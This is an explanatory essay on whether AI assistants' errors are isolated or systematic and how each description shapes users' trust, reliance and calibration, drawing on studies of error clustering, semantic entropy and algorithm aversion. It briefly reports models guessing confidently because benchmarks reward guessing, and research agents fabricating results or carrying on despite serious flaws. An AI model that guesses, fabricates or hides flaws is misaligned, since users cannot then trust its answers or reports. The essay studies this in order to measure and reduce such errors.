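# How describing AI errors as isolated or systematic affects user trust and calibration

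## What does it mean to call an AI's errors isolated or systematic?

Most answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini may be right, but some are wrong. When a company, a journalist or the assistant itself (in an apology) reports an error, they commonly describe it either as isolated, meaning a one-off lapse, or as systematic, meaning one more case of something the system keeps getting wrong. The choice of description may affect how much people trust the system afterwards and which of its answers they check.

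An AI's error is *systematic* if it recurs on a recognisable kind of question or under recognisable conditions, even if it is infrequent overall. An error is *isolated* if it doesn't belong to any recognisable kind of question on which the system fails unusually often. The definitions require the kind of question or conditions to be recognisable because a user can't act on a regularity that only an engineer with access to the model's internals could detect. A *failure pattern* is a regularity described in words that a user can apply, such as "it gets dates wrong".

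The distinction resembles an older one in measurement science. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error varies unpredictably. If a scale always reads two kilos heavy, its error is systematic, and its owner can subtract two kilos without knowing the cause. A user of an AI system can likewise act on a failure pattern without understanding its cause. But repeated measurements are of the same object, whereas users of an AI assistant mostly ask new questions, so they have to know which of these resemble the ones it got wrong before.

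Two hypothetical assistants, A and B, each answer the same 1,000 questions, 100 of which ask for a date. Each gets 100 answers wrong, so both are 90% accurate. A's errors are spread randomly across the questions, so about 10 of them concern dates. B gets 73 of the date questions wrong and 27 of the other 900. Suppose a user has time to check 100 answers and can always tell whether a checked answer is right. With A, the user will find about 10 errors whichever 100 answers they check. With B, checking a random 100 also finds about 10, but checking the date questions finds 73 and leaves an error rate of only 3% among the unchecked answers.

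### Frequency, clustering and persistence

In everyday use, "isolated" and "systematic" conflate how often errors occur, whether they cluster on a recognisable kind of question, and whether their cause will persist. These can vary separately, and public arguments about AI errors often depend on switching from one to another.

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, made errors that were both rare and systematic. Soon after the American launch in May 2024, people began sharing absurd examples, including advice to put glue on pizza. Google told The Verge, as 9to5Google reported, that these were "isolated examples" from "very uncommon queries". Days later the company published a longer account, *AI Overviews*, which described "patterns where we didn't get it right". The summaries handled nonsensical questions badly and repeated satire and forum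 jokes as fact. Almost nobody had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and few web pages addressed the question seriously, so the summary drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Both of Google's statements can be true, since "isolated" described how often the errors occurred and "patterns" described how they clustered. The account is Google's own and gives no error rates for the different kinds of query. Still, Google made more than a dozen changes aimed at broad sets of queries, which suggests that the errors had something in common.

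The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, used the vocabulary differently a year later. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) examined whether errors that the BBC had found earlier were "isolated or systemic". Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from four assistants, and 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. In the accompanying press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the union's media director Jean Philip De Tender said that the failings "are not isolated incidents" but "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". "Systemic" here means common and widespread. If a failing occurs in every language and country, knowing the language or country doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check, so these assistants are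 more like A with many more errors than like B. The likeness is only partial, because a reader could use two of the study's other findings to decide what to check. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the share of any other assistant.

If A made 450 errors instead of 100, still evenly spread, its errors would be frequent but isolated. Nearly half its answers would be wrong, but users would have no reason to single out any kind of question.

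The same error rate can also sound large or small depending on the wording. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 searches drawn from a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the summaries were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. The article adds that, at Google's scale, a 9% error rate means millions of wrong answers every hour. Google objects that the study has "serious holes". Even if the figure is right, neither "nine out of ten" nor "millions an hour" helps a user tell an assistant like A from one like B.

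People already expect each other's errors to cluster. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make more, and that we plan our checks accordingly. They say that language models' errors don't cluster by topic in this way. Researchers can test this claim by measuring how far errors cluster.

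Calling an error systematic can mean that it has a *stable cause*, one that people can expect to produce the error again. In January 2026, The Guardian reported misleading AI Overviews about liver blood tests, and Google removed the summaries for the searches that the newspaper had flagged. Android Authority noted that slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still brought up the same summaries. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but complained, in remarks carried by ARY News' *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data*, that "nit-picking a single search result" did not tackle the bigger issue. Google disputed the criticism, saying that its clinicians had found much of the flagged information accurate. Whether or not the information was accurate, removing summaries for particular searches treated the problem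 as isolated, while Hebditch's complaint implied a stable cause.

Whether errors are clustered is separate from whether their cause is stable. B's errors with dates are tightly clustered, but they might come from a broken calendar tool and stop as soon as engineers repair it. A might go on getting one answer in ten wrong for years because nobody can find anything in particular to repair.

There is a further property that is easy to confuse with all this, namely whether the system makes the same error when someone asks the same question again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times in most of their tests and split the error into two parts:

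error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as a steady preference for one wrong option, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The share of the error due to variance ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues stress that a model can have a lower error rate than another but a higher share of inconsistent errors, so consistency is separate from frequency. It is also separate from clustering. For each of its 100 failed questions, A could give the same wrong answer every time, even though the questions have nothing in common, while B could give a different wrong year at every attempt. Asking again would then reveal B's errors but not A's.

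*Error framing* is how a system's errors are described, including what the wording conveys about their rate (how often they occur), scope (whether they cluster) and cause (whether it persists). The description may be true or false. "It makes occasional mistakes" mentions a rate and suggests that the errors have no pattern and no lasting cause. An experiment that compares this sentence with "it has a persistent problem with dates" therefore changes rate, scope and cause at once, and any of them could explain a difference in users' reactions.

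### Trust and reliance

Those reactions also need separating into trust and reliance. Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Their review, *Trust in Automation*, covered autopilots and industrial controllers long before chatbots, but researchers on trust in AI use its definition more than any other, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). For an assistant that answers questions, *trust* is a person's attitude that it will give correct or helpful answers. *Reliance* is what the person then does with an answer, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it.

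Trust affects whether people rely on a machine, but does not fully determine it. Lee and See place trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and the intention to use it. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability can then affect whether the person acts on that intention. Someone who distrusts B's dates may still copy one out five minutes before a deadline. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information brought people's confidence closer to the system's real reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. An error description could easily do the same, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people accepted.

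The questionnaires also have problems. When Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on the most widely used scale, two separate factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a single range from one to the other. A person might therefore think well of B in general and still be wary of it. Definitions of trust also vary. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) treats trust as a willingness to rely, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. It also cites a count by Mehrotra and colleagues, who found that 75% of articles on appropriate trust in AI never defined it.

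*Overreliance* means accepting an answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same pair of definitions. As rates, each needs its own denominator:

- overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose the user accepts every answer they don't check. Random checks on either assistant catch about 10 of the 100 wrong answers, so the overreliance rate is about 90%. Checking B's date questions instead lowers it to 27%. Underreliance is zero in both cases, because checking never leads this user to reject a right answer. A user who can't check answers could reject all of B's date answers. This would remove 73 wrong answers, so overreliance would again be 27%, but it would also remove 27 of the 900 right answers, an underreliance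 rate of 3%. Rejecting all of A's date answers would remove 90 right answers and only 10 wrong ones.

Joint accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, cannot replace the two rates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies use it, testing only whether a person and machine together do better than the person alone. Someone who accepts every answer from B gets 90% of final answers right but has an overreliance rate of 100%.

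Many experiments count more narrowly because they have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records overreliance only when the person started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. The opposite failure is to start with a wrong answer and keep it after receiving correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and that the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. These figures are not comparable to the 90% above, since this kind of count excludes users who ask an assistant because they have no answer of their own.

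### Calibration and resolution

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See plot trust against the machine's capability, with good calibration on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Lee and See use *functional specificity* for trust that attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than to the machine as a whole. The two ideas are hard to separate for an assistant that takes every kind of question, so "resolution" here covers both and means how well trust rises and falls with reliability from one kind of question to another.

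A user's average trust can be exactly right even when its resolution is zero. Suppose a user gives every one of B's answers a 90% chance of being correct. This matches B's overall accuracy, but B gets only 27% of the 100 date questions right, so the user's trust is 63 percentage points too high there. On the other 900 questions B is right 97% of the time, so trust is 7 points too low. These errors cancel out in the average (100 × 63 = 900 × 7). In a survey about B's overall reliability, the user would appear perfectly calibrated but would still have no idea which answers to check. For A, the same 90% trust in every answer leaves nothing to improve, because A's accuracy doesn't differ between types of question.

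The Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probability judgements, measures the loss. It is the average squared difference between the probability the user gave each answer of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A user who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right scores 0.090 with either assistant. A user who gives B's date answers 27% and its other answers 97% scores 0.046, about half as much, though both users have the same average trust.

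### When the description is false

If we swap the descriptions, B's user hears that the assistant has "occasional lapses", and A's user hears that dates are the problem and assumes that A's error rates are like B's. The table shows the expected results alongside those of the true descriptions.

| Assistant | What the user hears | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors left in the other 900 | Errors the user expects there |
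|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Occasional lapses (true) | 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| A | Dates are the problem (false) | 100 date questions | 10 | 90 | 27 |
| B | Dates are the problem (true) | 100 date questions | 73 | 27 | 27 |
| B | Occasional lapses (false) | 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 90 |

With the false description, B's user misses about 90 wrong answers instead of 27, although their idea of how many remain is accurate. A's user catches as many errors as anyone could with 100 checks, but believes that 3% of the remaining 900 answers are wrong when 10% are. That belief gives them a reason not to double-check an important answer, such as a drug dose. If A's user rejects date answers outright instead of checking them, they lose 90 correct answers. The two false descriptions worsen the Brier score equally, from 0.046 to 0.090 for B's user and from 0.090 to 0.134 for A's user.

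The false description of A is easier to detect than the false description of B. A's user expects about 73 wrong dates and finds about 10, so the user can discover the mistake in the first batch of checks, if they make any. B's user expects about 10 errors in a random 100 answers and finds about 10. Because the total matches the false description, only someone who looked at the questions would notice that about seven of the ten errors were dates.

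## Are language models' errors in fact isolated or systematic?

If language models' errors don't cluster by topic, as Schneier and Sanders say, then real assistants resemble A, and a warning about "a problem with dates" would mislead people. If the errors do cluster, calling them "occasional lapses" would mislead people instead. Either description must be accurate to bring users' trust closer to a system's reliability.

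### Measuring a failure pattern

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures for deciding which groups of questions are worth warning users about:

- coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

B's date questions have a coverage of 0.73 (73 of its 100 errors) and an error ratio of 2.7 (73 wrong to 27 right). A's date questions have a coverage of 0.10 and an error ratio of 0.11 (10 wrong to 90 right). A useful warning needs both figures to be fairly high. Stringham and colleagues give "complex problem solving" as an example of a description that is too broad. It might cover many of a model's errors but would also include many questions the model gets right. A very narrow group of questions could have a huge error ratio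 but rarely come up.

An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, or an error rate of one third. Coverage is hard to interpret without knowing the group's share of the questions. Questions about dates account for 10% of A's errors, but they are also 10% of all the questions, so A is no worse at dates than at the other questions on average.

Stringham and colleagues applied the measures to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. They counted the standards on which each model's error ratio was at least 0.5. GPT-4o had one such standard, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together accounted for 37.6%. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Opus had four, while Sonnet and Haiku had seven each.

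So these models' errors cluster to some extent. If each standard has about the same number of problems, that one standard makes up about 2% of the test but more than 11% of GPT-4o's errors. Schneier and Sanders's claim is too strong, at least for these models and this subject. But nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors are on other standards.

The threshold alone could produce the "one against five" result, so the result does not establish that better models make more scattered errors. A model could get 1% of all questions wrong but 20% of the questions about fractions. It would fail on fractions at twenty times its average rate, yet its error ratio there would be only 0.25, too low to count as a failure pattern. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that highly accurate models may need a lower threshold.

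The counts could also be too low for other reasons. Stringham and colleagues left out one standard on which accuracy was 0%, because the extreme value would have skewed the analysis. That standard may be the clearest failure pattern in the set, unless the problems or the marking were at fault. They also point out that a low count may only mean that the labels don't match the real patterns. For example, a model might fail whenever a problem contains an irrelevant number, and grouping problems by curriculum standard wouldn't reveal it.

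On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5-turbo passed the threshold in all five mathematics subjects. These five patterns covered 100% of its mathematics errors, so a user could replace the patterns with the single rule of not using this model for the exam's mathematics. Only two health subjects passed, and together they accounted for 36.7% of the health errors, so a user would have something more specific to learn there.

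Someone also has to describe the pattern in words. Before teaching users, Stringham and colleagues tested whether automated methods could describe the patterns they had already found. When GPT-4o was given all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, its descriptions came close to a "strong match" with the known label in some cases. For virology, no method came that close. One description was "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms", which would discourage users from relying on the model for a large part of biology.

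### Evidence from newer models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applies a stricter test to a later model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone who looks through enough groups of questions will find one with a high error rate by chance. The researchers therefore fix a list of yes/no properties in advance, such as whether the question is long, and compare error rates on questions with and without each property. They then shuffle the yes/no labels at random to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. If the actual difference is large enough by that standard, they check it again on questions they had held back.

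In one test, the model had to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when getting from the project to the code took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. Each kind made up half of the 160 questions, so the three-lookup half had 52 of the 58 errors, a coverage of 0.90, and an error ratio of 1.9. These errors are about as clustered as B's. However, the researchers had built in the difference in difficulty to test whether their procedure would find it.

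They also tried two public tests, one with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs and one with questions about long documents. The model got 66 of 150 and 59 of 115 questions wrong, and none of the properties they tried passed the check. This is weak evidence that the errors were scattered, because the researchers' simulations show that with so few questions the procedure would confirm a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. For an 80% chance, the difference would have to be about 36 points in the first test and 46 in the second. B's gap of 70 points would probably have shown up if dates were on the list and common enough in the sample. A gap of 10 or 15 points, which users might still want to know about, would almost certainly have been missed.

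Models that fail more often seem to have more distinct patterns of error. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for failures, reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's error rate and the number of distinct clusters among its errors. This agrees with the MathCAMPS counts, though a clustering method may also find more clusters simply because it has more errors to group.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers more recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max, which worked as research agents on 100 tasks. It sorts their failures into 45 patterns. Four of these were among the ten most frequent for every model, while fabrication varied most between models. One common pattern, "failure to gate critical flaws" (502 cases), roughly means that the agent carried on despite a serious problem.

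These are kinds of mistake, whereas Stringham and colleagues use "failure pattern" to mean a kind of question. Knowing about the 502 cases doesn't help users predict which research task will go wrong, but it helps them know what to look for in any result. A description of a system's errors could usefully include either sort of regularity, but users would need to respond differently, by checking answers to certain kinds of question or by checking every answer for a certain fault.

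### Errors that change when someone asks again

Some researchers divide errors by whether they recur when someone repeats the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number used to randomize a model's choice of words. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly named the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named it as KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues separate such errors from those a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically.

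Their method for detecting arbitrary errors is to ask the question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The researchers then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings. With natural logarithms and equally probable answers, the entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning.

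Across 30 combinations of model and task, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored as less certain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using the entropy of the exact wording instead gave 69%. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors were a major part of the models' mistakes. Most of the models were small by today's standards, and the researchers withheld the source passages to make the questions harder.

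Repeating the question cannot expose an error that comes back every time, as Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024), adding that failures are most dangerous when a system is "confident and systematic". Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are. They took a model's wrong answer, drew 15 more answers to the same question, and called the error self-consistent only if all 15 had the same meaning as the first. As the Qwen and Llama models got larger, varying errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed level or increased slightly. For one Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy ranked a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent.

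The trend may be different on harder problems. Hägele and colleagues split error into a consistent and a varying part, and found that the varying share grew as models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and, if anything, less consistently on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' result, since they asked short questions about trivia and science. A user who asks twice should therefore catch more of a large model's errors on long, difficult problems than on simple factual ones.

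Farquhar and colleagues call an error "systematic" when it has a regular cause and the model repeats it. But the causes of arbitrary errors show that even these can occur on a recognisable type of question.

### Why models produce wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The answers were arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, but Kalai and colleagues explain why this kind of question leads to errors.

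Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the statistical distribution of a huge body of text. A model that has learned this distribution assigns a probability to every possible statement. One can therefore use it as a judge, by counting statements above a certain probability as valid and those below as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the model is a poor judge, it must also be a poor author. Leaving out small correction terms, the relation is:

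rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity

No rule connects people with their birthdays, so a model cannot work out a date that its training data didn't contain, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in training data.

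Errors therefore cluster on obscure facts, but users can only roughly tell which facts are obscure. They know that Einstein is famous and their dentist isn't, but not whether a moderately well-known chemist's birthday appeared in the training data never, once, or fifty times. Whether a kind of question is "recognisable" is partly a matter of degree, and many errors that look random to users may follow patterns in data they can't inspect.

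Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, though the right answer is 1. Language models process text in chunks, in this case D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts reliably. A warning about letter counting would therefore have been true of V3 but not of R1, even though the same company makes both. Mistakes in the training data also cause errors and are more likely to produce the same wrong answer each time.

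Kalai and colleagues stress that errors of this sort are not inevitable, because later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". But they argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

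Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises a model's average score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

Scoring of this kind is a stable cause of errors, since it will keep producing them until developers change it. But it affects every subject in which a model is unsure. Someone who learns that "the system guesses because its training rewarded guessing" knows something true and lasting about its errors, but still doesn't know whether to check the dates or the recipes. The mathematical lower bound also can't be used to estimate how many such errors remain in a current assistant that can search the web,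 because it applies to models straight after pretraining.

### When different models give the same wrong answer

If errors were pure accidents, different models would give the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and one with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

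Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated with one another.

So something about the questions attracts particular wrong answers. It might be a misconception common across the models' training data, or an option the examiner made especially tempting. Some of the agreement may not reflect errors at all, because if the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. None of this identifies a type of question that a user could recognise, since models might share errors on a hundred questions that have nothing visible in common.

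Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding may arise because the two studies count different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included the many that the second model may have got right. For example, if the second model fails on a fifth of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases, the agreement is 50% by Kim and colleagues' method and 10% by Tan and colleagues'. Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which have many more possible wrong answers than the three in a four-option multiple-choice question.

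A second assistant is therefore still a useful check for users, because it may well be right where the first was wrong. But agreement between two assistants is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest this is especially true of the best models.

### Does a high error rate in every country show a pattern?

The best-known claim that AI errors are "systemic" comes from the European Broadcasting Union's study of news answers. Journalists assessed answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, judging accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact. The core set contained 2,709 answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. The study found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue,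 which the accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit defines as one that "could materially mislead the user". EBU also reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Counting minor faults, 81% had some issue.

The toolkit calls the problem systemic because it affected all four assistants. The faults were therefore not isolated to a single product or language. Whether they show a failure pattern depends on the comparison. News as a whole would pass Stringham and colleagues' threshold, since 45 faulty answers for every 55 others is a ratio of 0.82. If the same assistants did much better on cookery or geography, "be careful with news" would be a good warning. The study covered only news, so it can't show whether they do, and an error rate that is high everywhere doesn't identify particular news stories that need more care.

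The difference between products is more informative. Gemini had a fault rate of 76%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini produced about 42% of the faulty ones, and the other three had an average fault rate of about 35%. This can help a reader choose an assistant, but someone who already uses Gemini learns only to be more careful in general and still has to find the faulty answers. Much of Gemini's poor result came from its sourcing, so it would be sensible to check its attributions first.

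These results come from the summer of 2025, and assistants have changed a good deal since. The EBU said at the time that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no newer round seems to have appeared. When the EBU called for new rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

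A different study from October 2026 did compare the effects of question and product on accuracy. The consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for a nonprofit, and NPR reported the results shortly before the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's story, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Three in four of the clear errors came from Claude or Copilot. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If the figures are right, "AI chatbots get voting information wrong" describes an average that fits few of the products, much as B's overall error rate of 10% matches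 neither its error rate on dates nor its error rate on other answers.

### What one line can truthfully say

A single model can make both kinds of error. GPT-4o failed unusually often on one school mathematics standard, but most of its errors were elsewhere and could not be grouped using the labels. Saying that the model "makes occasional mistakes" is true but omits the one warning users could act on. If users were truthfully warned about the weak standard and concluded that the other answers were safe, they would miss nearly nine errors in ten.

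An accurate one-sentence description of a model's errors needs one error rate for questions that fit the pattern and another for those that don't. In Repantis and colleagues' table-lookup test, the model gets about two in three answers wrong when it has to follow a chain of three lookups, and about one in thirteen wrong when a single lookup is enough. The overall error rate of 36% is also correct, but it is far from the rate for either kind of question. The description also has to name the model and the task because, as the letter-counting example shows, the next model may not share the weakness.

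Calling an error isolated also takes more evidence than calling errors systematic. Someone can show that errors are systematic by finding one pattern and confirming it on new questions, but to show that an error is isolated, they would have to rule out every pattern a user might recognise. Repantis and colleagues' simulations show that a test of 150 questions can easily miss a real pattern. A company that has looked only at the answer in the complaint doesn't have enough evidence for either description.

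## What do people infer from a single AI error?

Users often encounter an AI's errors one at a time, with nobody to explain them. For example, a user who happens to notice that an assistant gave the wrong year for a treaty has to decide whether the error was a lapse or a sign of a wider problem.

What people should infer from a single error depends on what they already believe about how such systems fail. Suppose a user thinks their assistant is equally likely to be A or B. A gets 10% of every kind of question wrong, while B gets 73% of date questions wrong but only 3% of others. One wrong date raises the probability that the assistant is B from 50% to 88% (73 ÷ (73 + 10)). The chance that the next date is wrong rises from about 42% to 65%, but the chance that any other answer is wrong falls from 6.5% to 3.8%, because B makes fewer errors than A on other questions. A user who thinks that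 assistants are either good or bad at everything would trust every answer less after the same error.

### How people explain a failure

Psychologists call a person's judgement about what caused an event an *attribution*. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, sorted the causes people give for success and failure by three properties. *Locus* is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, *stability* is whether it lasts, and *controllability* is whether anyone could have controlled it. A student who fails an exam might blame a lack of aptitude, which is internal, stable and uncontrollable, or a noisy room, which is external and probably gone by the next exam.

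People are more likely to expect a failure to recur if they think its cause is stable. Of two students with the same mark, the one who blames aptitude expects to fail again and the one who blames the noise doesn't. If people reason about machines in the same way, a user who thinks the assistant confuses two calendars will expect more wrong dates, while one who blames an overloaded server won't. Weiner, in *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, calls the findings on causes and expectations "definitively replicable". However, he is judging his own theory, which he built to explain how people see human successes and failures.

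An error with a stable cause is likely to recur, but stability doesn't tell users which kinds of questions it will affect. Weiner mentions *globality*, roughly how wide a range of situations a cause affects, as a possible further property. Confusing two calendars is a stable but narrow cause, so it gives users no reason to doubt a recipe. Bad training is both stable and global. Two users could therefore agree that an error will recur but check quite different answers, if only one of them thinks the cause is global.

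### Algorithms, people and the next system along

Research on single machine errors grew out of comparisons with human errors. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in which people watched an algorithm or a human make forecasts of real outcomes, such as the success of MBA students, and then chose whose forecasts to rely on. People who had seen the algorithm err became much less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*.

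*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) lists reasons that others have proposed for this bias. People may expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, or they may think algorithms can't learn from experience and will keep making systematic errors. In Weiner's terms, people who think an algorithm can't learn attribute its errors to a stable cause.

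Two experiments with 1,199 people suggest that some of the harshness toward algorithms' errors has little to do with what caused them. In one, either an admissions officer or an algorithm had to pick out 30 students who would fail to graduate, and missed 16 of them. People judged the algorithm more severely than the officer if they had read that colleges normally use human officers, but the difference shrank or disappeared if they had read that colleges normally use algorithms. Results from when algorithmic decisions seemed unusual may therefore exaggerate how people react now.

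Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond to the algorithm that failed. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether news of one algorithm's failure makes people expect another algorithm to fail, and whether news of one person's failure makes them expect another person to fail. Their 13 preregistered studies included 3,724 people in total.

Study 1a used a real story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person employed by Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps with a nationally representative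 American sample and with people who worked or had trained in technology.

| What people read | Will another algorithm err? | Will another person err? |
|---|---|---|
| A cut in care hours (Study 1a) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong welfare payments (Study 1b) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| A false accusation of fraud (Study 1c, technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Mostly wrong unemployment benefits (Study 2) | 5.44 | 4.77 |
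| The same failure (Study 3) | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same failure, plus a note that the systems or people differ (Study 3) | 4.64 | 4.45 |

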